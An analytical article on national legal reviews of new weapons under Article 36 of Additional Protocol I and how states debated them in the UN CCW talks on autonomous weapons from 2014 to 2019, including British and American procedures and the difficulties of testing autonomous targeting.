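# Legal reviews of new weapons in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2019

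## What Article 36 requires and how states carry it out

A legal review of a new weapon, or Article 36 review, is a state's own examination of whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. The name comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, the basic treaties on the protection of people in war. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Some governments, including the United Kingdom and the United States, presented national reviews as a main safeguard. This raised the question of whether each state's own legal check can keep unlawful autonomous weapons out of use, a question that had mostly occupied military lawyers until then.

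The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a new rule. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings of experts on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS, the term in CCW documents), and these took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), took over in 2017. It is open to every CCW party. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may also take part. The CCW parties had already urged all states to conduct legal reviews in 2001.

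### The text, phrase by phrase

Article 36 is one sentence long, and its drafters defined none of the key terms. Most interpretation starts from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, set out the ICRC's reading after government experts from ten countries had commented on drafts. The non-binding guide covers what a reviewer should examine and how a state might organise the work. The UK Ministry of Defence's short paper *UK Weapon Reviews* said in March 2016 that the ICRC was updating its guidance that year, and Patrick Griffiths wrote in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* in July 2019 that an update was on the way. No revised edition appears to have followed, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and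 the Article 36 Legal Review*, still uses the 2006 text.

The duty applies "in the study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so it covers a procurement project from first concept to purchase. Lawand advises a state that makes its own weapons to review them at the design stage, again during prototype testing, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys abroad must do its own review before signing and cannot rely on the seller's word or the exporting country's verdict. One reason to start early is that a state can spend money on a weapon for years before a lawyer finds it unusable. "New" means new to the state, so a decades-old design bought second-hand counts. A state must review a weapon again if a modification alters how it functions, and may need to do so after joining a new treaty.

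The phrase "weapon, means or method of warfare" covers more than weapons themselves. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin 2015), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains "means" as equipment that is not itself a weapon but adds to a force's offensive capability, such as a surveillance system whose data feed into targeting. "Method" refers to the way forces use a weapon, including tactics and rules of engagement. The UK Ministry of Defence lists data links and software for processing target data among the items that need review, so under the British interpretation an autonomous targeting function falls under Article 36 even if it guides an old missile. Governments differ on the scope of review. Germany applies the Protocol's new rules only to conventional weapons, and the US Navy's definition of a weapon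 excludes the ships and aircraft that launch it.

The words "in some or all circumstances" mean that reviewers must do more than check a list of bans. Poison is unlawful in every use, but when someone aims a precise weapon at civilians, it is the use that is unlawful, not the weapon. For cases between these, reviewers consider the weapon's "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every possible misuse. Lawand gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which forces could hardly use lawfully against a target in a populated area. She would approve such a weapon with conditions, which then go into the rules of engagement. Conditional approval seems to be the usual outcome, at least where there is evidence, so reviews more often affect how a state may use a weapon than whether it may own one. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*,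 report that the Dutch review commission, founded in 1978, had approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. German officials told them that a review settles the matter on legal grounds alone in only a small number of cases.

As for the rules themselves, the reviewer applies the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state. The work usually runs in a fixed order:

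1. Does a treaty or customary rule already ban or restrict this particular weapon, as with chemical weapons?
2. If not, does the weapon comply with the general rules? These forbid weapons that cause superfluous injury, weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and weapons likely to do widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage.
3. If no rule applies, is the weapon compatible with "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience"? Lawyers call this the Martens clause, and they disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful by itself.

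When the Geneva talks began, no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons, so reviewers had to rely mainly on the general rules. For these weapons, Boulanin also includes the rules on the conduct of attacks. Distinction allows attacks only on military objectives and combatants, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders normally apply both rules case by case, based on the facts available at the time.

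States also differ over which law a review should cover. Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK consider human rights law, partly because soldiers may have to use a weapon in peacekeeping or policing. American reviewers usually leave it out. Sweden and the UK also try to anticipate changes in the law, while Belgium does not. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same weapon without either making a mistake.

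Article 36 prescribes no method of review. Lawand infers that each party must at least have a standing formal procedure, whereas Buchan thinks an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser could satisfy the text. Other parties to the Protocol may ask a state about its procedure, but they have no right to see the result of a review. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, noted in an April 2016 briefing paper that a state need not even disclose that it is conducting a review. No international body checks whether states conduct reviews or how well they conduct them.

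### Who is bound, and who complies

As treaty law, Article 36 binds only the states that have joined Additional Protocol I. More than 170 have joined, including the UK. The United States has not, but it has run formal weapons reviews since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed.

Most parties to the Protocol do not seem to carry out the reviews they agreed to. In 2006 Lawand named six states that had given the ICRC the documents setting up their review procedures, and two more, France and the UK, that reported doing reviews but had not given it their instructions. Ten years later the campaign group Article 36 counted fewer than thirty states with known review processes. There is no good newer count. Buchan gives "fewer than 20" in 2026, but that figure comes from the 2019 article in The Strategist. The lower figure probably reflects a different idea of what counts as a known review,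 since the reported changes suggest an increase. Rain Liivoja, a law professor who has attended the GGE with academic and government delegations, noted in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* in 2024 that Estonia and Finland had formalised their procedures and France had issued instructions for its own. He still described reviews as the practice of "a handful of States". Even thirty would be less than a fifth of the Protocol's parties, and the obligation covers states that only buy weapons as well as those that build them.

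These numbers bear on a dispute over whether Article 36 reflects customary international law. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. If Article 36 reflects custom, the United States is legally required to conduct reviews. Proving that it does is difficult because of what lawyers call the Baxter paradox. Once nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. International courts have sometimes avoided this problem by treating very wide membership as evidence of custom.

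Buchan sees two obstacles to showing that reviews are a duty under customary law. The first is poor compliance. The second is that the only non-parties known to conduct reviews, the United States and Israel, decline to call them a customary duty. The US position in the GGE was that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", and its military manual presents reviews as policy. Israel told the CCW experts in 2016 that reviews are the best way for a state to make sure its weapons are lawful, but did not call them a customary duty. Buchan finds some support for custom in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which he reads as an earlier review obligation. That reading is generous, because in the passage that Lawand reproduces, the signatories reserve the right to reach a common understanding about future weapons, which is closer to the CCW's work than to a national review.

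The ICRC also derives a duty to review new weapons from the obligation to ensure respect for IHL, which appears in Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions and is itself customary. Buchan partly agrees, since a state that must respect IHL has to find out whether a weapon can comply before fielding it. But this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it applies only just before fielding and tests the weapon only against IHL. The argument from respect for IHL is the more persuasive of the two, but the duty it supports would leave a state outside the Protocol free to develop an autonomous weapon for years before any lawyer had to look at it.

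### A review in Britain

The British procedure is easy to follow because the Ministry of Defence published it. At the time, the ministry was also convening other governments to compare practice. If the ministry wants a missile whose software picks out targets from sensor data, the reviewers are serving military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence think tank in Shrivenham. The navy, army and air force each supply a lawyer, normally for three years. The centre is outside the three services' chains of command, so the service that wants the missile does not command the reviewers, although they all work for the same ministry.

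One lawyer follows the missile's development from the outset. Reviews take place at three milestones: when the ministry commits money to developing the capability ("Initial Gate"), when it commits to buying a particular missile ("Main Gate"), and when the finished missile enters service. Between reviews, the lawyer keeps in touch with the procurement team, which must hand over relevant documents as they become available, including results from trials and live firings or computer modelling. The lawyer lists this material in footnotes to the advice so that later readers can see which facts the conclusion rested on. The procurement team sees the draft, mainly to confirm that the lawyer has understood the technology. A second lawyer then reviews the work, and both lawyers sign the advice, which may record limits on how the armed forces can use the missile.

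In wartime, when troops need equipment urgently, the lawyers may deliver their review orally and write the full advice afterwards. Any change in a system's use or capability requires a further review, which could create a lot of work if engineers keep updating its software. The lawyers also keep a record when they decide that an item, such as a new tactical radio, needs no review.

The ministry's paper does not include an actual review or say how many weapons the lawyers have rejected or restricted. It says openness is limited because reviews contain classified data.

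### The American procedure and Directive 3000.09

In the United States, as Boulanin and Verbruggen describe it, the army, navy and air force each arrange their own reviews, and the records are classified. Defense Department policy, chiefly Directive 5000.01 of 2003, makes legality a condition of acquiring any weapon. The attorney often asks first whether the weapon is illegal per se, meaning unlawful in every use because of what it is. Department-wide policy does not fix the stage at which the review must happen and does not require one for new methods of warfare. An American attorney acting alone generally cannot attach conditions to a weapon's use, which a British reviewer does routinely. Urgent purchases can go through a faster acquisition channel, but they still need the legal review.

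Some autonomous weapons face a further layer of review in the United States. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Certain systems also needed approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions were substantial and included systems defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks, and systems applying non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic attack, against equipment.

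These two approvals are policy reviews, additional to the legal one, and are easier to set aside. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not cover early laboratory work and field experiments. According to the same article, the deputy secretary of defense may waive either review, or both, "in cases of urgent military need". It is also doubtful that the reviews have been used much. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the senior review. Outsiders could not tell whether the Pentagon had built nothing in the relevant category in seven years or the category was very narrow.

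A revised Directive 3000.09 replaced the 2012 version in January 2023 (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). It keeps the waiver and the approvals before development and before fielding. It adds the Pentagon's ethical principles for artificial intelligence and a working group for the senior reviews. Human Rights Watch found no radical change in it. DefenseScoop reporters spent months asking whether any autonomous weapon had been approved under the new text, but officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

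The directive was still policy in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described the directive's requirements for testing, operator training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapon" means and argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than start again.

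## 2014 to 2016: reviews offered in place of new law

At the first informal meeting, in May 2014, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons before any army fielded them. Governments that did not want such a treaty needed an alternative to propose, and most of them already had a duty to review new weapons. According to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, there was "significant discussion" of reviews at that meeting. At the second meeting, in April 2015, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, the UK and the US all recommended reviews in the opening debate as a way to assess autonomous weapons. That list comes from Wareham (2015), *Report on Activities*. Mary Wareham coordinated the campaign and was not neutral, but her reports cover the speakers country by country and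 quote many of them.

Article 36 counted six states that outlined their own review procedures at the CCW's meetings in 2015: Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the UK and the US. Germany suggested that the CCW could help make national procedures public, the Netherlands wanted to discuss peer review, and Switzerland hoped for an agreed set of best practices. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), the ICRC asked states to share their actual reviews of weapons already in service that can select and attack targets unaided, along with the limits they had placed on using them. Governments mostly discussed procedure and kept the results of their reviews private.

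Other states objected to the emphasis on reviews and transparency. China, India and Russia called the focus on transparency premature because governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, saw no need for the CCW to discuss a "purely national exercise". India asked why countries were meeting in Geneva if each could settle the matter at home.

### The British case

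The UK argued that IHL already governs every weapon, including those not yet invented. Its delegation told the 2015 meeting that there was "no reason to believe" IHL could not cope with an evolution in automation, and described the duty to review new weapons as a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". On this view, military lawyers would determine whether a weapon could be used lawfully before the armed forces received it, so a ban would add nothing. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) records that the delegation repeated the point in April 2016, when it saw no need for a pre-emptive ban so long as states checked, before approving a weapon, that it could be used lawfully.

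The UK also argued that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define". It understood a lethal autonomous weapon to be a machine that could understand what a commander wanted and why, and then choose its own actions without human oversight. The UK said it had no plans to acquire one. It wanted to keep existing highly automated weapons out of the discussion, which left them to ordinary national reviews. The lack of a definition is a weaker objection to a ban than it sounds, because negotiators do not usually start with a finished one. Gro Nystuen, an invited expert in 2016, told delegates that states tend to agree on a definition at the end of treaty talks.

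Britain went further than its allies in resisting new rules. In 2015 it was "not convinced" that even additional guidelines would be useful. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an April 2016 briefing paper, described the UK as apparently the only state to have explicitly ruled out new international law. The group added that British governments had taken similar positions early in the talks on incendiary weapons, landmines and cluster munitions.

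The case of cluster munitions is evidence against the British argument. The UK eventually joined the treaty banning them, and in a 2016 report to the UN, the UK Government said it had finished destroying its stockpile of more than 38 million submunitions in December 2013. The UK kept these weapons until governments negotiated a ban, whatever British lawyers had thought of them. Reviewers can try to anticipate changes in the law, as British reviewers do, but they cannot make those changes.

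### The American proposal

The United States proposed a CCW document on good practice in reviews at least three times. The first proposal seems to date from 13 November 2014, when Meier (2014), in *U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, suggested that the talks focus partly on how states evaluate new weapons. This could produce a set of best practices that the parties might adopt by consensus in time for their 2016 Review Conference. In April 2015 the delegation asked for agreement that November on an outcome document, either best practices or a political declaration. A year later, Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, asked only that the Review Conference "agree to begin work" on a non-binding text.

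The document would have covered the policy, technical and operational sides of a review as well as the legal one, and states could have used it for any weapon with advanced technology. Meier said that the document would not endorse autonomous weapons and called it an "interim step" while the talks continued. The British offered reviews as the final answer, but the Americans thought it premature to decide where the talks should lead and were ready to agree on reviews in the meantime. The Americans also had more at stake. Wareham names the US and Israel as the only states at the 2015 meeting that explicitly kept open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons.

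The fullest account of the legal reasoning behind the proposal is a statement of 16 April 2015 by the U.S. Delegation (2015). The delegation argued that a weapon is lawful unless a rule prohibits it, and that no rule of IHL specifically restricts autonomy. Some campaigners and governments had argued that the whole category was illegal under the Martens clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience. The delegation answered that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, but recognises that customary principles still apply where no specific rule does. It accepted that the clause was relevant to the ethical debate, but wanted delegates to distinguish what is illegal from what is morally undesirable.

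The US therefore argued that legal and moral questions about autonomy had to concern "a particular weapon for a particular use in a particular context". This is probably the best argument for reviews from these years. A system that shoots down incoming drones over open sea raises different problems from one that looks for fighters in a city, and a reviewer can treat them differently. The delegation added that autonomous functions might continue a trend towards more precise weapons and less harm to civilians.

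Still, the argument does not rule out every treaty. Article 36 wanted to prohibit systems that operate without "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Many governments had adopted that phrase since 2014, although they did not agree on what it required. A ban drafted in those terms could have allowed the drone defence, depending on how people used it.

### Britain's Weapons Review Forums

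While states debated reviews at the CCW, the UK brought together states that could compare how they conducted them. In September 2015 the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, where the British reviewers work, held what the UK Ministry of Defence called the first international Weapons Review Forum. Fourteen states were the main participants. The ministry also invited academics, the ICRC, the British Red Cross and some non-governmental organisations to contribute in writing or send delegates. The states held some sessions among themselves and opened others to selected academics, procurement teams and people from the defence industry.

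The conference covered how each state checks whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and what the others could learn from its method. The ministry did not name the fourteen states or publish any conclusions. The government announced a second conference for October 2016, again to share best practice. If that meeting produced agreed findings, they do not seem to be public.

The forums were a sensible way to improve reviews. Lawand, who headed the ICRC's arms unit, called the UK a "key voice" in promoting Article 36 worldwide. In the same talk, reported in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems*, Lawand credited the CCW debate with drawing "unprecedented levels of attention" to a neglected duty. But fourteen states is a small group compared with the 121 that belonged to the CCW at the time, and exchanging methods left each state free to approve any weapon it liked.

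### What the critics were objecting to

The dispute in Geneva was over whether legal reviews were enough, and hardly anyone argued that states should stop conducting them. In November 2015, Goose, in *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and Incendiary Weapons, CCW Annual Meeting*, told governments on behalf of Human Rights Watch that reviews alone would have "no real impact". But eighteen months earlier Docherty, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, had urged states to conduct reviews, and to do so openly. She thought they could support a ban by showing when a technology was about to become a prohibited weapon.

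The group Article 36 also wanted more and better reviews. It proposed that the CCW discuss reviews of all weapons separately, so that they would not be neglected in the debate over autonomy. It was also studying how regulators handle pesticides, medicines and nuclear power. Its early findings supported automatic re-examination when new evidence of harm appears, and independent bodies to enforce compliance.

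The ICRC took a position between the two camps and did not call for a ban or a moratorium in these years. Its statement to the third meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2016), described national reviews and international talks as "complementary and mutually reinforcing". But the ICRC had already said in November 2015 that questions about the human role in using force could not be left "solely" to national reviews, and that states also had to look for common ground on the limits of autonomy.

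### The objections and the replies to them

Article 36 began its April 2016 paper by pointing out that only a state thinking of acquiring an autonomous weapon would review it. That state could conduct the review in secret, and other governments would have no formal way to object, even though they might one day face the weapon. Supporters of reviews could answer part of this objection. A state can publish its procedure without giving away classified data, and it could perhaps also publish the conditions it sets, as the ICRC had asked.

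Supporters of relying on national reviews had no real answer to the objection that, by design, the state that wants a weapon also decides whether it is lawful. But a state determined to have a weapon can also refuse to join a treaty banning it. Docherty replied that a ban stigmatizes a weapon, which can influence even states that have not joined.

The second complaint was that reviewers in different countries would reach different conclusions. Brazil asked the experts at the 2015 meeting whether each state would end up with its own benchmarks. The group Article 36 expected reviewers to interpret the law narrowly as well as inconsistently, and feared that each approval would make the next one easier. The obvious remedy was for states to cooperate more. Meier said that a best-practices document would promote "consistency and quality" in reviews by all states. Boulanin said that states might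 also want to cooperate because testing autonomous systems takes a lot of money and expertise, and shared methods could bring the cost down.

Such cooperation would probably have made reviews more thorough, but states would still have differed over which law to apply, and the document would not have been binding.

The lack of an agreed standard for human control was a harder problem. In Article 36's *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), the group listed what weakens a commander's control over a weapon that finds its own targets:

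- The weapon operates for a longer time.
- It covers a wider area.
- It relies on looser indicators of what counts as a target.
- There are more people and objects around that match those indicators.

A reviewer could set a limit on each of these, but had no rule for deciding whether an hour was acceptable and a week was not. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", had the advantage of covering design and testing as well as the moment of attack, but it did not settle that question either.

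The campaign group Article 36 acknowledged that meaningful human control still had no definition. It offered only four proposed elements: predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. A government could fairly say in 2016 that no standard was ready to put into a treaty, but that was a reason to negotiate one rather than let each state's lawyers invent their own in private.

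India raised the related question of when an existing weapon becomes a new one that needs a review, since autonomy is added gradually. The British practice of reviewing any change in use or capability deals with this fairly well for states that follow it.

The group Article 36 said there was no evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. In April 2016 India asked the states that conduct reviews how often they had rejected a weapon, and Wareham's account records no answer. Article 36's own evidence was thin, though. It cited a 2012 journal article, and two of that article's four authors, Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, also spoke for the group in Geneva. Secrecy would hide successes as well as failures, and when a lawyer gets a design changed early, there is no rejection to count. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether reviews had ever stopped a problematic weapon.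 This is awkward for the governments that were asking others to rely on reviews, since they held the records and could have released at least the number of rejections.

Some critics thought reviews addressed the wrong question altogether. The group Article 36 argued that the issue was a general shift in human control over force, which examining one weapon at a time would miss. It also objected to leaving decisions about the future of warfare to small teams made up largely of lawyers, which in Britain would have meant three military officers. The United States answered that ethical questions deserved discussion but should not be confused with legal ones. That is a fair point about what lawyers should do, but it does not settle who would decide the ethical questions if the talks produced only guidance on reviews.

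China raised a historical objection in 2015, asking why states had later created the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention if Article 36 was sufficient. The group Article 36 made a similar argument from the CCW's negotiating history in its *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016), saying that states had set up the convention partly because they realised that national reviews would prevent only some problems.

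Defenders of existing law could reply that landmines and cluster munitions had a record of harm when governments banned them, whereas most delegations agreed that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Human Rights Watch had a counterexample in blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995 before armies had adopted them. That precedent answers the British objection about definition less well, because a laser designed to blind people is much easier to describe than a degree of autonomy.

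### The decision of December 2016

The third informal meeting ended on 15 April 2016 with a recommendation that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts. The group would work on a definition, consider how IHL applied, and look at ethics, arms races and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The text also mentioned legal reviews of weapons. India said it could accept this reference if the chair added the words "in the context of LAWS", and he did. Russia thought more formal talks premature but did not block the recommendation. Acheson (2016), in *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6*, welcomed the prospect of a formal group but regretted how little it would have to deliver. The group's task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", not to negotiate a treaty.

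When the Review Conference opened on 12 December, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, CCW Fifth Review Conference* (2016) described a choice between serious progress and a "holding pattern" while the technology advanced. Four days later the parties adopted a declaration, included in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), in which they undertook to "urge and support" states that did not yet review new weapons to start doing so. Review conferences had issued similar appeals in 2006 and 2011. The declaration's paragraph on reviews does not mention best practices, so after two years of American proposals the commitment had barely changed. The parties also created the GGE, where the argument over reviews moved in 2017.

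## 2017 to 2019: whether a review can judge an autonomous weapon

The GGE held its first session from 13 to 17 November 2017. The informal meetings had mostly dealt with whether national reviews could take the place of new law. In the GGE, several governments also wrote papers on the more technical question of how much a lawyer can find out about an autonomous weapon before anyone uses it.

### The American test

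The United States gave a detailed official answer in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a working paper dated three days before the session opened. American reviewers generally check whether a treaty binding the United States or a customary rule prohibits a weapon in all circumstances, which would make it illegal per se. As in 2015, the delegation saw no such rule against autonomy, so a weapon does not fail review because a computer helps to operate it. Reviewers also ask whether a weapon is "inherently indiscriminate". It is not if forces could use it in line with distinction and proportionality in some circumstances, particularly in the way they intend to use it.

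This test does not cover most questions about targeting. Whether a building is a military objective on a given day depends on who is in it and what they are doing, and a lawyer in a procurement office cannot know that years ahead. The United States concluded that lawyers can answer most such questions only when they know the facts of a particular operation.

The American test is narrower than Article 36, which also covers weapons that would be unlawful only in some circumstances. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Germany introduces a weapon only if its forces could use it lawfully in a sufficiently broad range of realistic operations. A weapon that was safe only in empty desert might therefore pass the American review, if the army meant to use it there, but fail the German one.

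The United States acknowledged that autonomy changes what a reviewer can examine. If engineers can program how a weapon will behave in a possible combat situation, lawyers can consider the legal implications of that programming while the weapon is still in development. For instance, they could ask what the software does when a vehicle it has identified as a target drives into a crowd. Lawyers reviewing a rifle have nothing comparable to examine, because the soldier makes that decision later.

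Part of what used to be a commander's decision is therefore made while the weapon is being developed. The United States accepted that people who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could face consequences, at least under domestic law. It also held that a mere malfunction does not violate the law of war, even if it kills civilians, and that the law of war itself does not require rigorous testing. That last point is awkward for a government that recommends reviews, because a lawyer can hardly judge programmed behaviour without test results. American policy requires the tests, but other states could accept the legal argument without adopting the policy.

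Boulanin and the United States also disagreed about what the weapon itself must be able to do. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that a truly autonomous weapon would have to be able to follow the rules on attacks, including proportionality, and that no existing weapon could weigh military advantage against civilian harm. The United States answered in 2017 that the law binds people and does not require a weapon to make legal determinations. It pointed out that homing missiles have never had to make them. The American reading seems better, because a commander can decide that an attack is proportionate before launching a weapon that cannot assess proportionality. But this reading relies heavily on the commander's ability to predict what the weapon will do.

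### Three ways of using autonomy

In March 2019 the US delegation returned to this problem in *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It described three ways forces might use an autonomous function, and each calls for different evidence from testing, doctrine and legal review.

In the simplest case, the function helps a weapon hit a target that a person has already chosen. For example, an operator sees an enemy air-defence system and fires a missile that homes in on it using a stored library of the electromagnetic signals such systems emit. The legal analysis is almost the same as for a weapon without the function. Tests have to show that the missile finds the intended target accurately and consistently. If they show that the function only improves the accuracy of an already lawful missile, commanders may rely on it, and choosing the improved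 missile could count as a precaution to protect civilians. If the missile strikes civilian objects at random, it is inherently indiscriminate and should fail the review.

Autonomous functions can also advise an operator who then decides whether to attack. Counter-battery radar, which calculates where incoming shells came from, is already in service. Tests of such a system have to measure how often it mistakes a civilian object for a military one. The United States said that whether an operator may act on the advice also depends on how urgent the decision is and what other information is available. An operator who is under fire and has intelligence reports that support the system's assessment could reasonably rely on a system that rarely makes this mistake, but should look further if there is time and other evidence contradicts the assessment.

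Doctrine and training therefore have to teach operators when to doubt the system, which may be harder than it sounds. Boulanin had warned of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. A reviewer who sees only the software's test scores will miss this bias, so the trials should include the people who will use the system.

The most difficult use is against targets that nobody knew about when the weapon was switched on. For example, a commander who fears rocket attacks might activate a system that shoots down any rockets that arrive. The United States argued that this can be lawful if the commander means to attack only military objectives, the system selects them reliably enough, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. It suggested precautions such as rounds that destroy themselves in flight, warnings to civilian aircraft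 and continued monitoring. The review has to establish more for this use than in the other cases because no person will check each target before the weapon fires.

The delegation compared this use to laying anti-tank mines, which forces can lawfully do without a specific tank in mind. The comparison supports the legal point, but it also helps the other side, because governments wrote a separate CCW protocol on mines instead of leaving them to the general rules of IHL and national reviews.

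The United States also warned that a weapon developed for one of these uses could cause unanticipated problems in another. For example, a missile tested against targets picked by an operator may do badly if a commander sends it to search an area. The 2019 paper describes the review as a chance to check doctrine, training and procedures, and to confirm that the engineers responsible for reliability have done their work. This is a much broader job than testing whether a weapon is illegal per se, and it is hard to reconcile with American attorneys' limited power to set conditions.

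### A worked example

This example is invented, but the arithmetic applies to any system that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. Suppose an aerial drone searches an area for military vehicles and attacks them without human approval. In tests, it flags 95% of military targets and 1% of civilian objects. Assume it looks at every object once and attacks everything it flags.

| Military targets | Civilian objects | Correct attacks (average) | Wrong attacks (average) | Share of attacks that are wrong |
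|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 47.5 | 1 | about 2% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 47.5 | 10 | about 17% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 47.5 | 100 | about 68% |

The drone and its test scores are the same in every row, and only the number of civilian objects changes. In the last row, 68% of attacks hit civilian objects. Even if the drone detected all 50 targets, that share would fall only to 67%. To bring it back to 2%, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%.

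A reviewer could approve this drone for open country, and that might be enough under the American test if the army planned to use it there. The approval would not show whether a commander could lawfully use it in a town, where anyone who knew the figures probably could not comply with distinction. The use in the first row is not automatically lawful either. IHL sets no acceptable percentage of errors, and if the one civilian object is a full bus, the expected harm may be excessive.

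Soldiers make mistakes too, and the United States suggested comparing a system's false alarms with a person's. The comparison is fair, but an average rate doesn't show that soldiers can become more careful when they notice that nearly every vehicle in a street is civilian. A drone will do this only if its designers have programmed it to.

Limits recorded in the review could deal with much of this. A state willing to accept at most one wrong attack in ten could restrict the drone to places with no more than about ten civilian objects for each military target. Commanders can rarely count so precisely, so a practical limit would probably be cruder. For example, the drone might be allowed to attack on its own only in open desert and for one hour, with an operator approving each attack anywhere else. Boulanin recommended such limits on the duration of an attack, the environment and the type of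 target.

Some countries already have a way to make such limits binding. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, conditions in the Netherlands go into operating instructions or directives from the chief of defence, and they bind all the armed forces. The Dutch commission can also require a further review after a set period, and it extensively modified one of its opinions in 2015. Belgian reviewers have recommended guidelines on safe distances for non-lethal weapons, using results from a laboratory that fired the weapons at substitutes for the human body and modelled the impact on computers.

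But the limits are only as reliable as the 1% figure, which came from the objects the testers happened to use. A town may contain other objects that the software mistakes for military vehicles far more often.

### What reviewers and engineers found hard

Boulanin's 2015 study grew out of a seminar in Stockholm with France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, the UK and the US, all of which had experience of reviews. A central worry was predictability. Software relies on its designers' model of the world, so a weapon may react unexpectedly when something happens that the model does not cover.

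At an event in Geneva in April 2018, Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency said that an autonomous system works within its "design space", the conditions it was built for, and soon becomes unpredictable outside them (Digital Watch, *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, 2018). He thought perfect predictability was impossible and recommended extensive testing and competent operators. The audience then asked about another gap, the impossibility of conducting a legal review during an operation.

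Australia was more confident, calling it a "logical impossibility" for an uncontrolled or unpredictable system to pass a weapons review. This is true of a review that works as it should, but it assumes that reviewers can recognise an unpredictable system, and Hagström argued that nobody can test a weapon in every setting.

Test results are also hard to turn into a verdict. Boulanin noted that a weapon might recognise a lawful target 30, 80 or 100% of the time, and that no general rule sets which figure is good enough. Each figure is also statistically uncertain. In the invented example, testers who wanted to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate was below 0.01% would have to show the drone roughly 30,000 different civilian objects without it making a mistake.

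Opaque software also makes autonomous weapons hard to review. Testers have to examine the sensors and the software separately and then the complete weapon, which may itself depend on satellites or ground radar that can fail. The software can have millions of lines of code, too many for a reviewer to check once the weapon is finished, so in some cases a dedicated team of engineers has to test it during development. Boulanin concluded in 2015 that there was still no reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomy. According to a US Air Force report he quoted, the lack of suitable methods prevented the certification of "all but relatively low levels of autonomy".

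Existing review procedures are poorly suited to weapons that learn after approval. The duty to review modifications and Belgium's rule of repeating a review when relevant new information appears both work only if somebody notices that there is something to review. Engineers know they have changed a weapon when they install new software, but a weapon that adjusts its own behaviour in the field may no longer match the version the lawyers approved, without anyone having made a decision that would trigger a new review.

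The simplest answer would be to stop the weapon from learning after testing and treat every later version as a modification. That keeps the review meaningful but gives up some of the benefit of learning. The United States counted software updates among the advantages of autonomous weapons because they could make a weapon better at avoiding civilian casualties. Updates could do this, but one that improves performance against one kind of object may worsen it against another, so somebody has to repeat at least some of the tests.

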